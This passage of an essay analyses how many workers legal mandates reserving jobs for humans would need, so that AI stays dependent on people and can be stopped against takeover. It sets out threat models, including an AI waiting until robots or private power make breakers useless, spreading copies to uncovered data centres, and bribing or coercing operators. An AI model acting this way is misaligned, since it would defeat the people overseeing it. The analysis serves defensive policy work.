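# How many workers human chokepoints against AI takeover would require

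## Human chokepoints and the objection from a shrinking workforce

A human chokepoint is a physical task that AI systems need done and that only people can do or may legally do. Current examples include running a power station, replacing a failed server and repairing the machines that etch computer chips. A mandate is a legal rule that reserves such a task, or a particular post, for people. Supporters of mandates hope that AI systems that cannot run without human workers will stay under human control, or will at least have a reason to keep humans alive. Critics reply that ageing countries cannot spare the workers. The strength of that objection depends first on how many workers a mandate would require.

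### Takeover by machines that still need hands

An AI takeover is an event or slow process in which AI systems gain lasting control over the course of civilisation and people lose the means to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, even prosperously, but have no real influence over the future. Disempowerment by AI is a takeover even if it kills no one. This matters for chokepoints because an AI's need for human labour is a much greater obstacle to killing people than to ruling them.

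A post published by the research group AI Impacts describes how AI depends on human workers. Data centres draw power from a grid whose power plants people run, and people also make replacements for the grid's many parts when they break. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world. Much of the know-how is unwritten and held by engineers who learned it on the job.

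In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave the name "self-sufficient AI" to AI that no longer needs human workers. She defined it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Just to stay switched on, such systems would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations, and later find substitutes as materials ran short. Nothing like this exists yet, and in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree by decades about when it will.

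Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as capability. AI systems that could do every job in the chain might still not be self-sufficient if people had kept some of the jobs. In her example, people still build and maintain the power plants. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not manage to build and deploy the necessary robots before the grid failed, though she adds that they could find a creative way round the problem. A law can therefore affect whether the milestone is reached by changing which jobs people keep.

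### Keeping the dependence on purpose

People maintain the grid because machines cannot yet do it well enough, not because anyone chose this arrangement. Once machines can, this dependence on people will end unless someone acts to preserve it, as a mandate would.

Readers proposed an early version of the idea in comments on an article by Lee in the newsletter Understanding AI. One suggested banning robots dexterous enough to fix power lines or swap out servers, writing, "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". Another preferred a milder rule that would allow repair robots but let only on-site operators control them, with perhaps ten robots per person. The ban's defender replied that inspectors can tell whether a robot has human-level hands but cannot easily tell whether it has a wireless connection, and conceded that a ban would have a huge economic cost.

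The two rules also differ in whether the plant has robots that can do the work. A ban would keep them out, while the operator rule allows them. If all the operators died, only a control lock would keep the robots from working, and nobody would be left to enforce the law. Requiring a person to operate equipment that could do the job without them therefore gives that person a veto, which may be worth having, but it adds little to AI's dependence on people in Cotra's sense.

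### The deterrence argument

The idea that machines will spare us because they need us is old. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, trace it to Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would probably treat people kindly because the machines' existence depended on ours. AI Impacts makes the modern version of the argument, that for an AI in anything like today's society, murdering everyone is suicide. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, and to survive it needs electricity and chips, which people supply. Killing those people before it can replace them would defeat its goals.

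AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do the jobs itself, but argues that without practice it would be staking its future on untested skills. People would also find it much easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture than to notice that it had hidden aims. An AI that did not care about surviving might not be deterred, but AI Impacts argues that such an AI would probably lack long-term goals, and so much of the motive for seizing everything. It acknowledges, though, that murder-suicide happens among humans.

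A commenter on the post complained that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and the complaint is partly fair. Chips last five to seven years, so an AI would have that long to learn to make more. On the first day, it would need only good reason to expect a working chip industry before the old hardware wore out. Electricity is the tighter limit because a data centre needs it every second, although the surviving plants would have far less demand to meet with most other customers gone.

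Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the argument into a bargaining model. People and AI divide a stock of resources. Write θ for the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce with no human help. An AI that cares nothing for people gains only the remaining fraction, 1 − θ, from their cooperation, so that is the largest share of resources it would give up to keep them working. If machines alone could produce 70 per cent of what they produce with human help, people could bargain for 30 per cent at most. People may also be able to do damage if the bargain fails, by switching things off for instance. Call that damage γ, again as a fraction of the AI's full output. Without any goodwill on the AI's part, people can stay better off than they were before AI only if

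share of resources people need < 1 − θ + γ.

In these terms, a mandate is an attempt to hold θ down by law while the technology pushes it up. A reserved off-switch affects γ instead. Mohseni assumes that θ rises and γ shrinks as AI grows more capable, and concludes that dependence gives people time to make AI systems care about human welfare but cannot substitute for that care.

Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI bargains or plans. In their evolutionary model, families of AI systems suffer shared failures, and people restore some of the systems afterwards. If AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so AI numbers fall and so does the harm they do. Under the model's assumptions, AI then cannot drive humanity extinct. This protects only against extinction, since people may still fare badly, and the protection weakens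 as AI systems learn to restore themselves.

Deterrence also leaves many risks unaddressed. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and keep control of it, while still relying on people for key physical tasks, since they could manipulate or coerce those people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists ways a rogue AI without adequate robots might gain power: covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, paying individuals or companies, and attacking critical infrastructure. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might enslave or persuade the skilled workers it needs, but expects this to be much harder with a workforce spread across the world than with a small, chosen group. If that is right, it is a reason to want many indispensable workers.

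### The pressure to automate, and the demographic objection

Few firms will keep people in a job for the sake of deterrence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a company that insists on close human oversight is likely to lose ground to one that does not. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing, while a skilled worker takes years to train. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions, which have few counterparts for machines. States face similar pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those that resist to eventually give way to those that don't.

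People will hand over control of infrastructure willingly and enthusiastically, without having to be tricked, according to *Takeover Not Required* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate once they can, and doubts that regulation would delay them by more than a couple of years. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at the research organisation RAND looked for ways to restrict dangerous combinations of robotic abilities. They found few, if any, comprehensive ones that would not put economic competitiveness at risk.

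All of that applies to any country. The demographic objection adds that in an ageing one, even a government determined to keep its mandate would struggle to staff it. The objection has four steps:

1. Mandates need workers, and enough of them to matter in a national labour market.
2. The workforces of ageing countries are shrinking.
3. Scarce workers cost more, so each reserved post becomes more expensive to fill.
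4. So governments will relax the rule.

The background to steps 2 and 3 is real. *Germany's AI rollout is being sold as a fix for its worker shortage* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Germany lacks hundreds of thousands of skilled workers a year and presents AI as part of the remedy. *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026) describes how East Asian policymakers likewise treat AI more as a workforce strategy than as a threat to jobs. Some of the automation on offer is aimed at the likely chokepoints. *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages* (News On Japan) reports that Hitachi showed systems for maintaining critical infrastructure at a September 2026 exhibition, and that its chief executive cited a projected Japanese shortage of 11 million workers by 2040.

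Step 4 is a prediction about politics. A government short of workers has a motive to repeal a staffing rule, but it might not, because governments do keep expensive rules when they think safety depends on them.

Step 1 is the premise to test, because the strength of the rest of the objection depends on it. A hypothetical mandate that took 5,000 Japanese workers would add less than 0.05 per cent to Hitachi's figure of an 11 million worker shortage, which is too little for a finance ministry to notice. If the mandate took two million workers, it would add about 18 per cent, and the objection would look very strong.

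Automation could also cause a shortage of trained workers, whether or not the population shrinks. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over much of the repair work, trained people may be hard to find when a disaster happens. Kulveit and colleagues add that workers and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. A mandate might then fail because a country has too few electricians, even if many people there are looking for work.

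### Three numbers at one power plant

A count of the people involved in a chokepoint could refer to any of three groups. The workers AI depends on are everyone whose labour now keeps AI systems running and growing, whether or not any law reserves their jobs for humans. The mandated workers are the people needed to fill the posts that a mandate reserves for humans. The workers whose refusal is enough are the smallest group that could stop an AI system by declining to work or switching it off.

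Suppose, with made-up figures, that a gas-fired power plant is the only source of electricity for one data centre. The plant employs 60 people. Another 2,000 elsewhere extract the gas, run the pipeline, make spare turbine parts and do major overhauls. The law reserves two control-room posts for humans, day and night, and forbids the plant to run if either is empty.

Counting only the power supply, AI depends on 2,060 workers. About ten workers are mandated, because keeping one post filled around the clock takes roughly five people, allowing for shifts, holidays and sickness. If the law reserved every job at the plant for humans, 60 would be mandated.

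The number of workers whose refusal is enough is harder to determine, because it depends on how long the stoppage has to last. One operator can stop the plant by walking out, but only until a colleague takes over. To keep it shut for a month, nine of the ten would have to refuse, since the remaining operator cannot fill two posts at once. If the owner may bring in qualified operators from another town, the plant might be running again within days even if all ten refused.

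That last case follows from a general result in Mohseni. When an AI can buy the same help from any of several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than it would be with no bargain, however badly the AI needs the help. Suppliers have leverage only if nobody can undercut them, as when a coalition jointly controls the input. The 2,060 workers can therefore be necessary as a group even though no individual gas worker or turbine fitter has any power over the data centre.

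The three numbers can also change independently. Suppose machines take every job that the law does not reserve for humans. The number of workers AI depends on then falls from 2,060 to ten, but the law still requires ten operators, and it still takes nine of them to cause a lasting stoppage. If machines could also run the control room and only the law kept them out, the plant would no longer depend on anyone in Cotra's sense. The operators could still shut it down, but their deaths would not stop it for long.

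The demographic objection applies only to the workers a mandate would require. At this plant, that is ten people or 60, depending on which posts the legislature chose to reserve. The nine operators who could keep the plant shut are a separate count. Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems is an estimate of how many workers AI depends on, and anyone who mistakes it for the number a mandate would require will think the objection unanswerable.

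## The case that a few thousand people would be enough

The case for a narrow mandate, a rule covering a few posts at a limited number of sites, starts from what an AI system outside human control needs to keep running. It needs electricity, cooling and working chips at every moment, and new chips within a few years. Because it needs all of these, people can keep the ability to stop it by holding on to only one, provided the system has no way around that one.

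A little arithmetic shows why this makes the numbers small. Let w be the number of people whose refusal would shut down one supplier. Where several suppliers can stand in for each other, all of them have to shut down, so their numbers add up. Power and chips cannot stand in for each other, so losing either is enough. This gives

workers whose refusal is enough = the smallest, across all needs, of (the sum of w over every supplier of that need).

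Suppose a data centre can draw power from the grid, which ten people could cut off, or from a gas plant next door, which another ten could shut. Cutting off its power then requires all 20 to refuse. If its chips come from one factory that 5,000 people could close, those 5,000 aren't needed, because stopping the power takes fewer people. But if one of the power suppliers runs without people, refusals can't cut off the data centre's power.

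Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends something close to its premise. It argues that rival governments can deter each other from bids for AI dominance because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, through methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper is about states attacking each other's projects, not workers declining to run them. Getting from its argument to a number of workers requires an inference based on figures that other organisations collect for other purposes.

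### The power feed at large data centres

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres. Their computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other overheads bring that to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, accounts for 1.2 GW of computing equipment, and the top five together account for 28 per cent of the total. Fifteen of the sites are in Texas.

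Sites like these are hard to hide, so a government that wanted to post people at the largest ones would know where to send them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features visible from above together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units outside the buildings, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's researchers once found an Amazon site in Mississippi knowing only its county. Diesel generators also normally need an air quality permit, and the permit file often gives the address, the owner and the number of generators. Even a data centre that opens on its own power supply will almost always connect to the grid eventually.

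The grid's controllers could cut a data centre's power, and so could electricians on the site, by opening its breakers. Texas has gone furthest in giving the controllers legal authority to do this. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes a 2025 state law that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect data centres remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. The same law governs data centres that connect directly to an existing power plant. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) lists two of these that regulators approved that spring, one of 265 megawatts (MW) beside a wind farm and one of 760 MW beside a gas plant. Each must reduce its electricity use or switch to backup generation within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT's control room.

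Legislators wrote these rules to keep power flowing to other customers, and a data centre that switches to backup power can keep computing. Still, the rules give control rooms legal authority to order a very large data centre off the grid.

A mandate at the sites themselves would take about ten people per site to fill two reserved posts day and night, or about 990 people for the 99 tracked sites. The rest of the world's AI computing is harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that its tracked sites held 46 per cent of the total on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, and warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a large share. If power is roughly proportional to computing, the untracked sites have about 18 GW if the tracked share is 46 per cent and 37 GW if it is 30 per cent. The smaller the untracked sites are, the more of them it takes to make up that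 power, and the more posts a mandate would have to fill.

| Average size of untracked sites | Workers worldwide if tracked sites hold 46% of computing | Workers worldwide if they hold 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 159 MW (the tracked average) | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| 50 MW | 4,700 | 8,300 |
| 20 MW | 10,200 | 19,300 |

"A few thousand" is therefore right if most AI computing sits in big buildings, but several times too low if much of it does not. The difference hardly matters to the demographic objection, because even the largest figure in the table, which covers the whole world, is under 0.2 per cent of the shortage projected for Japan alone.

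Data centres are also getting larger, which supports the narrow view. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the law requires two posts at each site's main breakers, a 1,200 MW site needs no more people there than a 50 MW site. Computing could then grow several times over with little change in the number of mandated workers.

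### Grid control rooms

Reserving the grid's control rooms for people would take few workers away from other jobs, because people already fill those posts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* counts 8,600 Americans who worked in 2025 as distributors and dispatchers, directing electricity from power stations through substations to users. Another 5,200 operated nuclear reactors and 29,800 ran other power plants.

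US rules already come close to mandating human operators for the power grid. A reliability standard set out in a filing by FERC, the federal energy regulator, requires grid organisations to staff their real-time control positions with certified system operators. The standard was designed to ensure competence rather than to prevent AI takeover, but a mandate could build on it by requiring the certified operator to be human and able to overrule the software.

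The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 8,700 power dispatchers in 2035, almost the same number as now, even though it thinks some of their tasks, such as rerouting power in an outage, are suited to automation. If that forecast is right, a mandate to keep human dispatchers would add almost nothing to the demand for labour over the decade. It would require extra workers only if automation went much faster than the bureau expects. At the American ratio of dispatchers to people, a country with Japan's population would need about 3,100. That is a tiny number, but dispatchers take several years to train, so the country would have to plan for retirements.

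The control room is a weaker chokepoint than the breaker at the site, though, because control-room operators can cut off the public supply but not the data centre's on-site generators.

### Chips and the machines that print them

The chip industry is the most concentrated link by number of firms. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes the Dutch company as the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which print the finest features on the most advanced chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, comes one step later in the supply chain. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components treats TSMC as the source of two of the three parts it tracks, the advanced silicon wafers and the packaging that joins processors to memory. Epoch AI also found that four chip designers, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of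 that packaging and of high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

TSMC's dominance may be weakening. Tom's Hardware judged that no other contract chipmaker had competitive volume at the most advanced levels in 2025. But TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the newest, 2-nanometre generation of processes in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter. ASML's position looks safer because no other company sells EUV machines.

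Even a single firm can employ a lot of people. ASML has more than 44,000 staff and 5,100 suppliers. Reserving every job at ASML alone for humans would take more than twice as many people as the most pessimistic entry in the table above. A narrow mandate would have to cover a single step, such as commissioning each new machine at the customer's factory. ASML sold 535 systems of all kinds in 2025. If four people had to spend a week approving each one, about 50 people could do the work.

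A walkout at ASML would take effect slowly. A wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips, so chips already in production would keep arriving for months, and factories would keep printing more with the machines they already have. A walkout could limit how fast AI's hardware grows, but it could not stop a system that was already running.

The narrow case therefore depends on the power feed, and most objections concern ways to get around the feed.

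### Generators behind the fence

The diesel generators that make data centres easy to spot from above also make them hard to switch off from outside. Epoch AI reports that builders often install enough backup to carry a site's peak load, though the largest sites increasingly have much less than that. Some sites also have their own power station. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which runs AI for OpenAI, has gas turbines next to the buildings. If an operator cuts the public supply to a site like this, the generators may start and keep it running.

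Texas regulators closed one legal gap in July 2026. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that their ruling established that emergency cuts to a data centre with an attached power plant can exceed the plant's capacity. If a site used 300 MW and its plant produced 200, regulators could order it to cut more than 200. The ruling extends their authority over the power such a site takes from the system, but it does not provide for anyone to stand at the diesel generators and keep them off.

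A better reply is to move the reserved post to the switchgear between the servers and every source of power. People there could cut the power whether it came from the grid, a turbine or a diesel engine. This is why the table above is based on posts at sites and not on the grid's dispatchers. Inspectors would have to check that no cable bypassed the breaker, and they could start from the permits that list a site's generators. On-site generation would then require design and inspection but few extra workers.

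### Copies in other buildings

The narrow case is harder to make for software, because software can move. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping one copy of a system ends the wider activity only if the other copies depend on it or somebody can stop them too. If all 99 tracked sites shut down, about 54 per cent of the world's AI computing would still be running, with a range of 21 to 70 per cent given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate. It also wouldn't be obvious which sites to shut first, because rental deals between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret, and outsiders may not know whose models run in a building.

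Defenders of a narrow mandate can answer that ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than the buildings that house it. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Congress could therefore in principle require them to keep human-held breakers at every site they own, including those abroad if the host countries agreed.

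The remaining 29 per cent would still be out of reach, and a copy of a model could run on a very small part of it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA processor. One per cent of that is equivalent to 150,000 H100s, enough to run a great many copies of a large model.

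So a mandate at the big sites could take away most of an AI system's computing without shutting it down. That would badly hinder a system that needed millions of copies working at once to run an economy or a war, but not one that needed only to survive and wait. To stop the second kind as well, the mandate would have to extend to smaller sites and more countries, which raises the number of workers towards the 20,000 further down the table. That is still a small number, but getting every country with a spare data centre to agree looks much harder than finding the staff.

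### Chips in the warehouse

Stockpiles matter mainly to the chip supply. Most of the world's AI processors are recent purchases, so many have years of use left. The machines that print chips last far longer. ASML reports that about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If every ASML employee walked out tomorrow, AI systems would have plenty of chips for years, and factories would go on making more.

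But old chipmaking machines last because people maintain them. ASML has spent about ten years on a programme to keep a 1990s model in service until at least 2035. Its engineers have had to redesign electronic parts that suppliers no longer make and recover knowledge lost when older colleagues retired. An AI system that took over a chip factory would have to do the same upkeep on more complicated equipment, so losing servicing would probably disrupt production sooner than losing the supply of new machines. Either way, the chip link would take months or years to work. It could support a power link by making a long siege harder to survive, but it is a poor substitute for one.

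Stockpiled chips do not weaken the power link, because they still need electricity to run. The risk is that somebody installs them in a building with no reserved post, which is the problem of copies again.

### An AI that waits

A patient AI system would behave well until it had something that made the breaker irrelevant: robots that could hold a site by force, a private power supply that nobody had inspected, or enough computing in a country without a mandate. People would discover that the breaker had failed only when they tried to use it.

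The usual answer is that waiting is risky for the system, because people can use the time to improve their tests, catch it preparing a bypass, or train its successors better. A legal mandate should lengthen the wait by keeping people at the breaker even after robots could replace them.

Nobody knows how long the wait would last, though Cotra's doubts about regulation suggest that it could be short. Timing is therefore a serious objection to relying on a narrow mandate for decades, but a weaker one to using it for a few years while people work on something better. The mandate also has a physical weakness. An ordinary breaker gives the two people beside it a veto, but the power would keep flowing if a takeover began with their deaths. A breaker that opened by itself unless a person renewed it every few hours would bring the AI system closer to really depending on them, but it would cause an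 outage whenever someone was late. Even then, the AI system could try to bribe or threaten the two people on shift.

### Nobody wants to pull the switch

Even if the breaker works and a person is beside it, someone has to decide to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people detecting a danger, understanding it, deciding what to do and then intervening. Reserving posts at the breaker helps only with the last step. Testing may miss the behaviour that matters, and by the time anyone notices it, other people and systems may have acted on the harmful output.

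Dependence on AI makes the decision to shut a system down harder still. If banks, hospitals, phone networks and delivery firms all run on the same AI systems, a shutdown could do enormous harm within hours, and the evidence that one is needed will probably be ambiguous. An organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still find it almost impossible to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki think that independent fallback systems, staff who remember how to work without the AI, and rehearsed procedures would make a shutdown less harmful.

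In Texas, ERCOT sends data centres a warning, then an instruction to cut their load, then notice that they may resume, and it treats this sequence as routine. Regular practice could make an emergency order less shocking. But the Texas sites may switch to backup generation, so their customers need not lose any service. The practice therefore tests whether data centres obey instructions about their power supply, but not whether a government would accept a day without their services.

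Hiring more operators would not overcome that reluctance, so the objection doesn't change the number of operators needed. But the mandate's full cost is larger than its payroll, because hospitals and banks can keep working while the AI is off only if someone builds and maintains their fallback systems. A count of reserved posts doesn't include those workers.

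## The case that crews are needed at every plant, port and depot

Two people at a breaker can stop a data centre only while they are alive, willing and within reach of it. The case for a broad mandate, which covers whole crews at every site of a kind, is that AI also depends on a great deal of physical work, and that dependence is harder to remove. Somebody has to repair power lines after storms, fix seized pumps, dig ore and unload ships. While machines can't do all of that, an AI that lost its human workers would run down whether or not anyone reached the breaker. On this view, a narrow mandate that covers only the breaker does not preserve this dependence. Once robots run the mines, the lorries and the repair depots, an AI could get rid of the two people at the breaker and carry on. To keep AI dependent on people, the law would have to keep them in those other jobs too.

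Timothy B. Lee came close to this position in an early article for Understanding AI. He observed that hardly any robots had the agility to fix overhead power lines or buried fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Replying to readers, he agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed not letting AI control weapons and other key infrastructure, rather than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

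Lee also doubted that money would solve the problem for an AI. Even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers at keyboards, it would still need a permit for a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and recruits would work out what they were building. The AI could avoid officials by building on a deserted island, but the island would have no port or airport, and building them might take years.

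One reader replied that keeping people in physical jobs would sacrifice a lot of productivity, and that training AI systems to pursue what people want would cost less in the long run. Lee gives reasons to think that an AI would need many people's cooperation, but doesn't say how many, or which of their jobs a law would have to reserve for humans.

### Tens of millions, or a few thousand

In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median guess of 50 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never comes. Lee did not dispute Cotra's guess that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, but they disagreed about how far that number could fall.

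Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, an AI population that a thousand people could sustain. The people would do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee expects something like this a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra then said she was also imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the few remaining tasks, as in a nearly automatic factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee still said that a few thousand people would not be enough.

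Lee's reason is that the jobs left for people are scattered. People climb telephone poles, go into crawl spaces to connect cables, cut timber and work in mines. A robot might do 99 per cent of such a task, but somebody has to be there for the rest. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Lee did not know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of workers.

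The staffing rule from the power-plant example shows how much work geography does in this argument. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work of a 60-person plant, the remainder would be about half of one person's job. But if that remainder could come up at any hour, the plant would need someone on site day and night, which takes about five people. The crew would shrink by 92 per cent, not 99. More generally,

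workers AI depends on ≥ 5 × the number of sites that need a person present at all times.

Cotra's estimate of a few thousand workers can be right only if the world has no more than about a thousand such sites. That number looks very low if every mine, port and large substation in the chain counts. The estimate looks less implausible if most of the leftover work can wait a day or two, since one travelling crew could then serve dozens of places. Lee's argument is therefore much stronger for breakdowns than for planned maintenance.

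Growth in output also supports Lee's case. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand production. If machines do 99 per cent of the work and output rises a hundredfold, the firm employs as many people as before.

He also argued that if an AI needed only a thousand human workers, it could replace them with bad humanoid robots that broke down every week, because it could afford to keep repairing or replacing a thousand of them. Robots have to be good and cheap only because there is so much for them to do. If that is right, the number probably won't stay at a few thousand for long, because an AI that needed so few people would be close to needing none.

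Neither of them had counted anything or was discussing a law that reserves jobs. Cotra said she wants a detailed map of the whole production chain, showing what people do, what robots do, and how many people could die today without affecting AI systems. She wants to track the number over time because a takeover gets easier to imagine once a few thousand coerced people or willing defectors would be enough.

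### Maps without workers

At least two groups have since published maps of the chain. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* charts 109 stages, from quartz deposits to chatbots, with 213 links between them, and places them at 394 sites. It marks 32 stages as chokepoints, meaning that one company, country or site controls most of the supply, whether or not people do the work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses public data to chart the organisations involved and their dependencies on one another. Neither map includes data on workers, so Cotra's question about bodies remains open.

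Most of Globaia's 394 sites are chip factories, plants, mines and offices belonging to well-known suppliers. A list that short cannot include every power station, port and road depot those suppliers rely on. Five people at each listed site would come to about 2,000, which seems to favour the low guess, but that total leaves out workers at the unlisted sites.

The routes on the map are better evidence for the broad view than the number of dots. Brazilian sugarcane becomes an insulating film inside NVIDIA's processors. Ukrainian steel mills supplied neon for chipmakers' lasers. An AI that relied on a steel mill for neon would also need the mill's ore, fuel, railways and repair crews. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy behind AI from the rest of the economy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* likewise describes the chain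 as a network, not a line or a tree.

However, an AI that needed steel mills only for their neon would not need the whole steel industry. One small mill, one quarry and a short stretch of railway might be enough. Tens of millions may be a fair guess at how many people are involved now, but they serve eight billion customers, most of whom want things other than AI. An AI might need far fewer people, and no published map shows how many fewer. In her post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period when robots do much of the work and nobody can tell how hard the remaining people would be to replace.

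### Skills that nobody wrote down

A head count also treats workers as interchangeable, but many are not. Of the kinds of dependence that AI Impacts describes, engineers' unwritten know-how matters most for the broad view, because better robots would not supply it. AI Impacts notes that most people already have fully capable hands and still need years to learn a trade. Other organisations have found the chip industry's local expertise difficult to copy.

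Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks stayed, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings one particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on those skills because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn a new job by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first. Lee questioned the profit motive, since a chip factory might not run much faster without its staff. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC is not expanding quickly enough to meet AI companies' demand. Collier added that a shortage of trained workers keeps hindering American attempts to bring chipmaking home.

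The incentive Cotra describes applies to chip factories, but it is weaker further up the supply chain. Few companies will spend heavily to automate a small maker of valves or photographic chemicals, so unwritten skills may survive longest at such firms. A law meant to preserve these skills would have to cover obscure suppliers as well as famous companies.

### How long things run with nobody there

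If people stopped all this work at once, parts of the system would fail within hours and others would last for years. The most detailed public estimate for power is in a question-and-answer column about a zombie outbreak, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, in which Una drew on months spent in power-plant control rooms. Coal plants are the most vulnerable. Bulldozers push the coal onto a conveyor, the bunkers above the burners hold eight to 24 hours' supply, and operators must answer a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, automatic shutdowns at many coal plants within 12 to 18, and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within a day.

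The column dates from the early 2000s, when coal supplied half of American electricity. Coal's share has since fallen a long way, and gas has replaced much of it. Una's contacts thought the pipelines that supply gas plants would hold their pressure for one to three days. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also estimates that fossil-fuel plants would run for no more than 24 hours. Neither estimate comes from a test, and both assume an empty control room. An AI could respond to many of the alarms through the plant's software, but it would still need a way to drive the bulldozer.

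Servers fail much more slowly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers on a Meta training job using about 32,000 AI chips. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions. Software finds most faulty servers and removes them from the job but doesn't repair them, though many don't need repair. *Leto* (2026) cites production reports in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a smaller study.

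Those figures allow a rough estimate of how fast an unrepaired data centre would shrink. Let f be the daily failure rate per server and r the share of failures that a restart cures. If every other failure costs one server for good, then

time until half the servers are gone = ln 2 ÷ (f × (1 − r)).

With f at 0.0023, an unrepaired fleet would halve in about 13 months if restarts cure 22.7 per cent of failures, and in about three years if they cure 73 per cent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, which would halve the fleet in 14 to 34 months. An AI with robots could extend these times by salvaging parts, but one broken cooling system could shut down a whole building overnight. Either way, an AI with no repair crew could not count on the five to seven years that a chip can last.

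| System | With nobody attending | With preparation and lighter use |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 12–18 hours | Six months or more, from coal on site |
| Gas plant | 1–3 days | Little longer, unless people keep the wells and pipelines going |
| Nuclear plant | A few days to a week | A year or more, until refuelling |
| Hydroelectric plant | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |
| Servers | Half lost in one to three years | Longer, with salvaged parts |

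The power figures in the table are Una's, and the server figures follow from the calculation above. The figures for cooling and electrical equipment inside the data centre probably fall between the two. When the pandemic reduced crews in 2020, advisers at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, wrote in Mission Critical's *Minimizing Critical Facility Risk During COVID-19 Pandemic* that operators should postpone infrared scans, quarterly power-system visits and risky tests. They also told operators to review the list of postponed work every month. So a data centre can put off much of its maintenance for weeks. But the institute warned that the risk of failure rises with delay, and its *Data center PUEs flat since 2013* (2020) states that the institute's two highest grades of data centre require staff around the clock.

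### Cutting off everyone else

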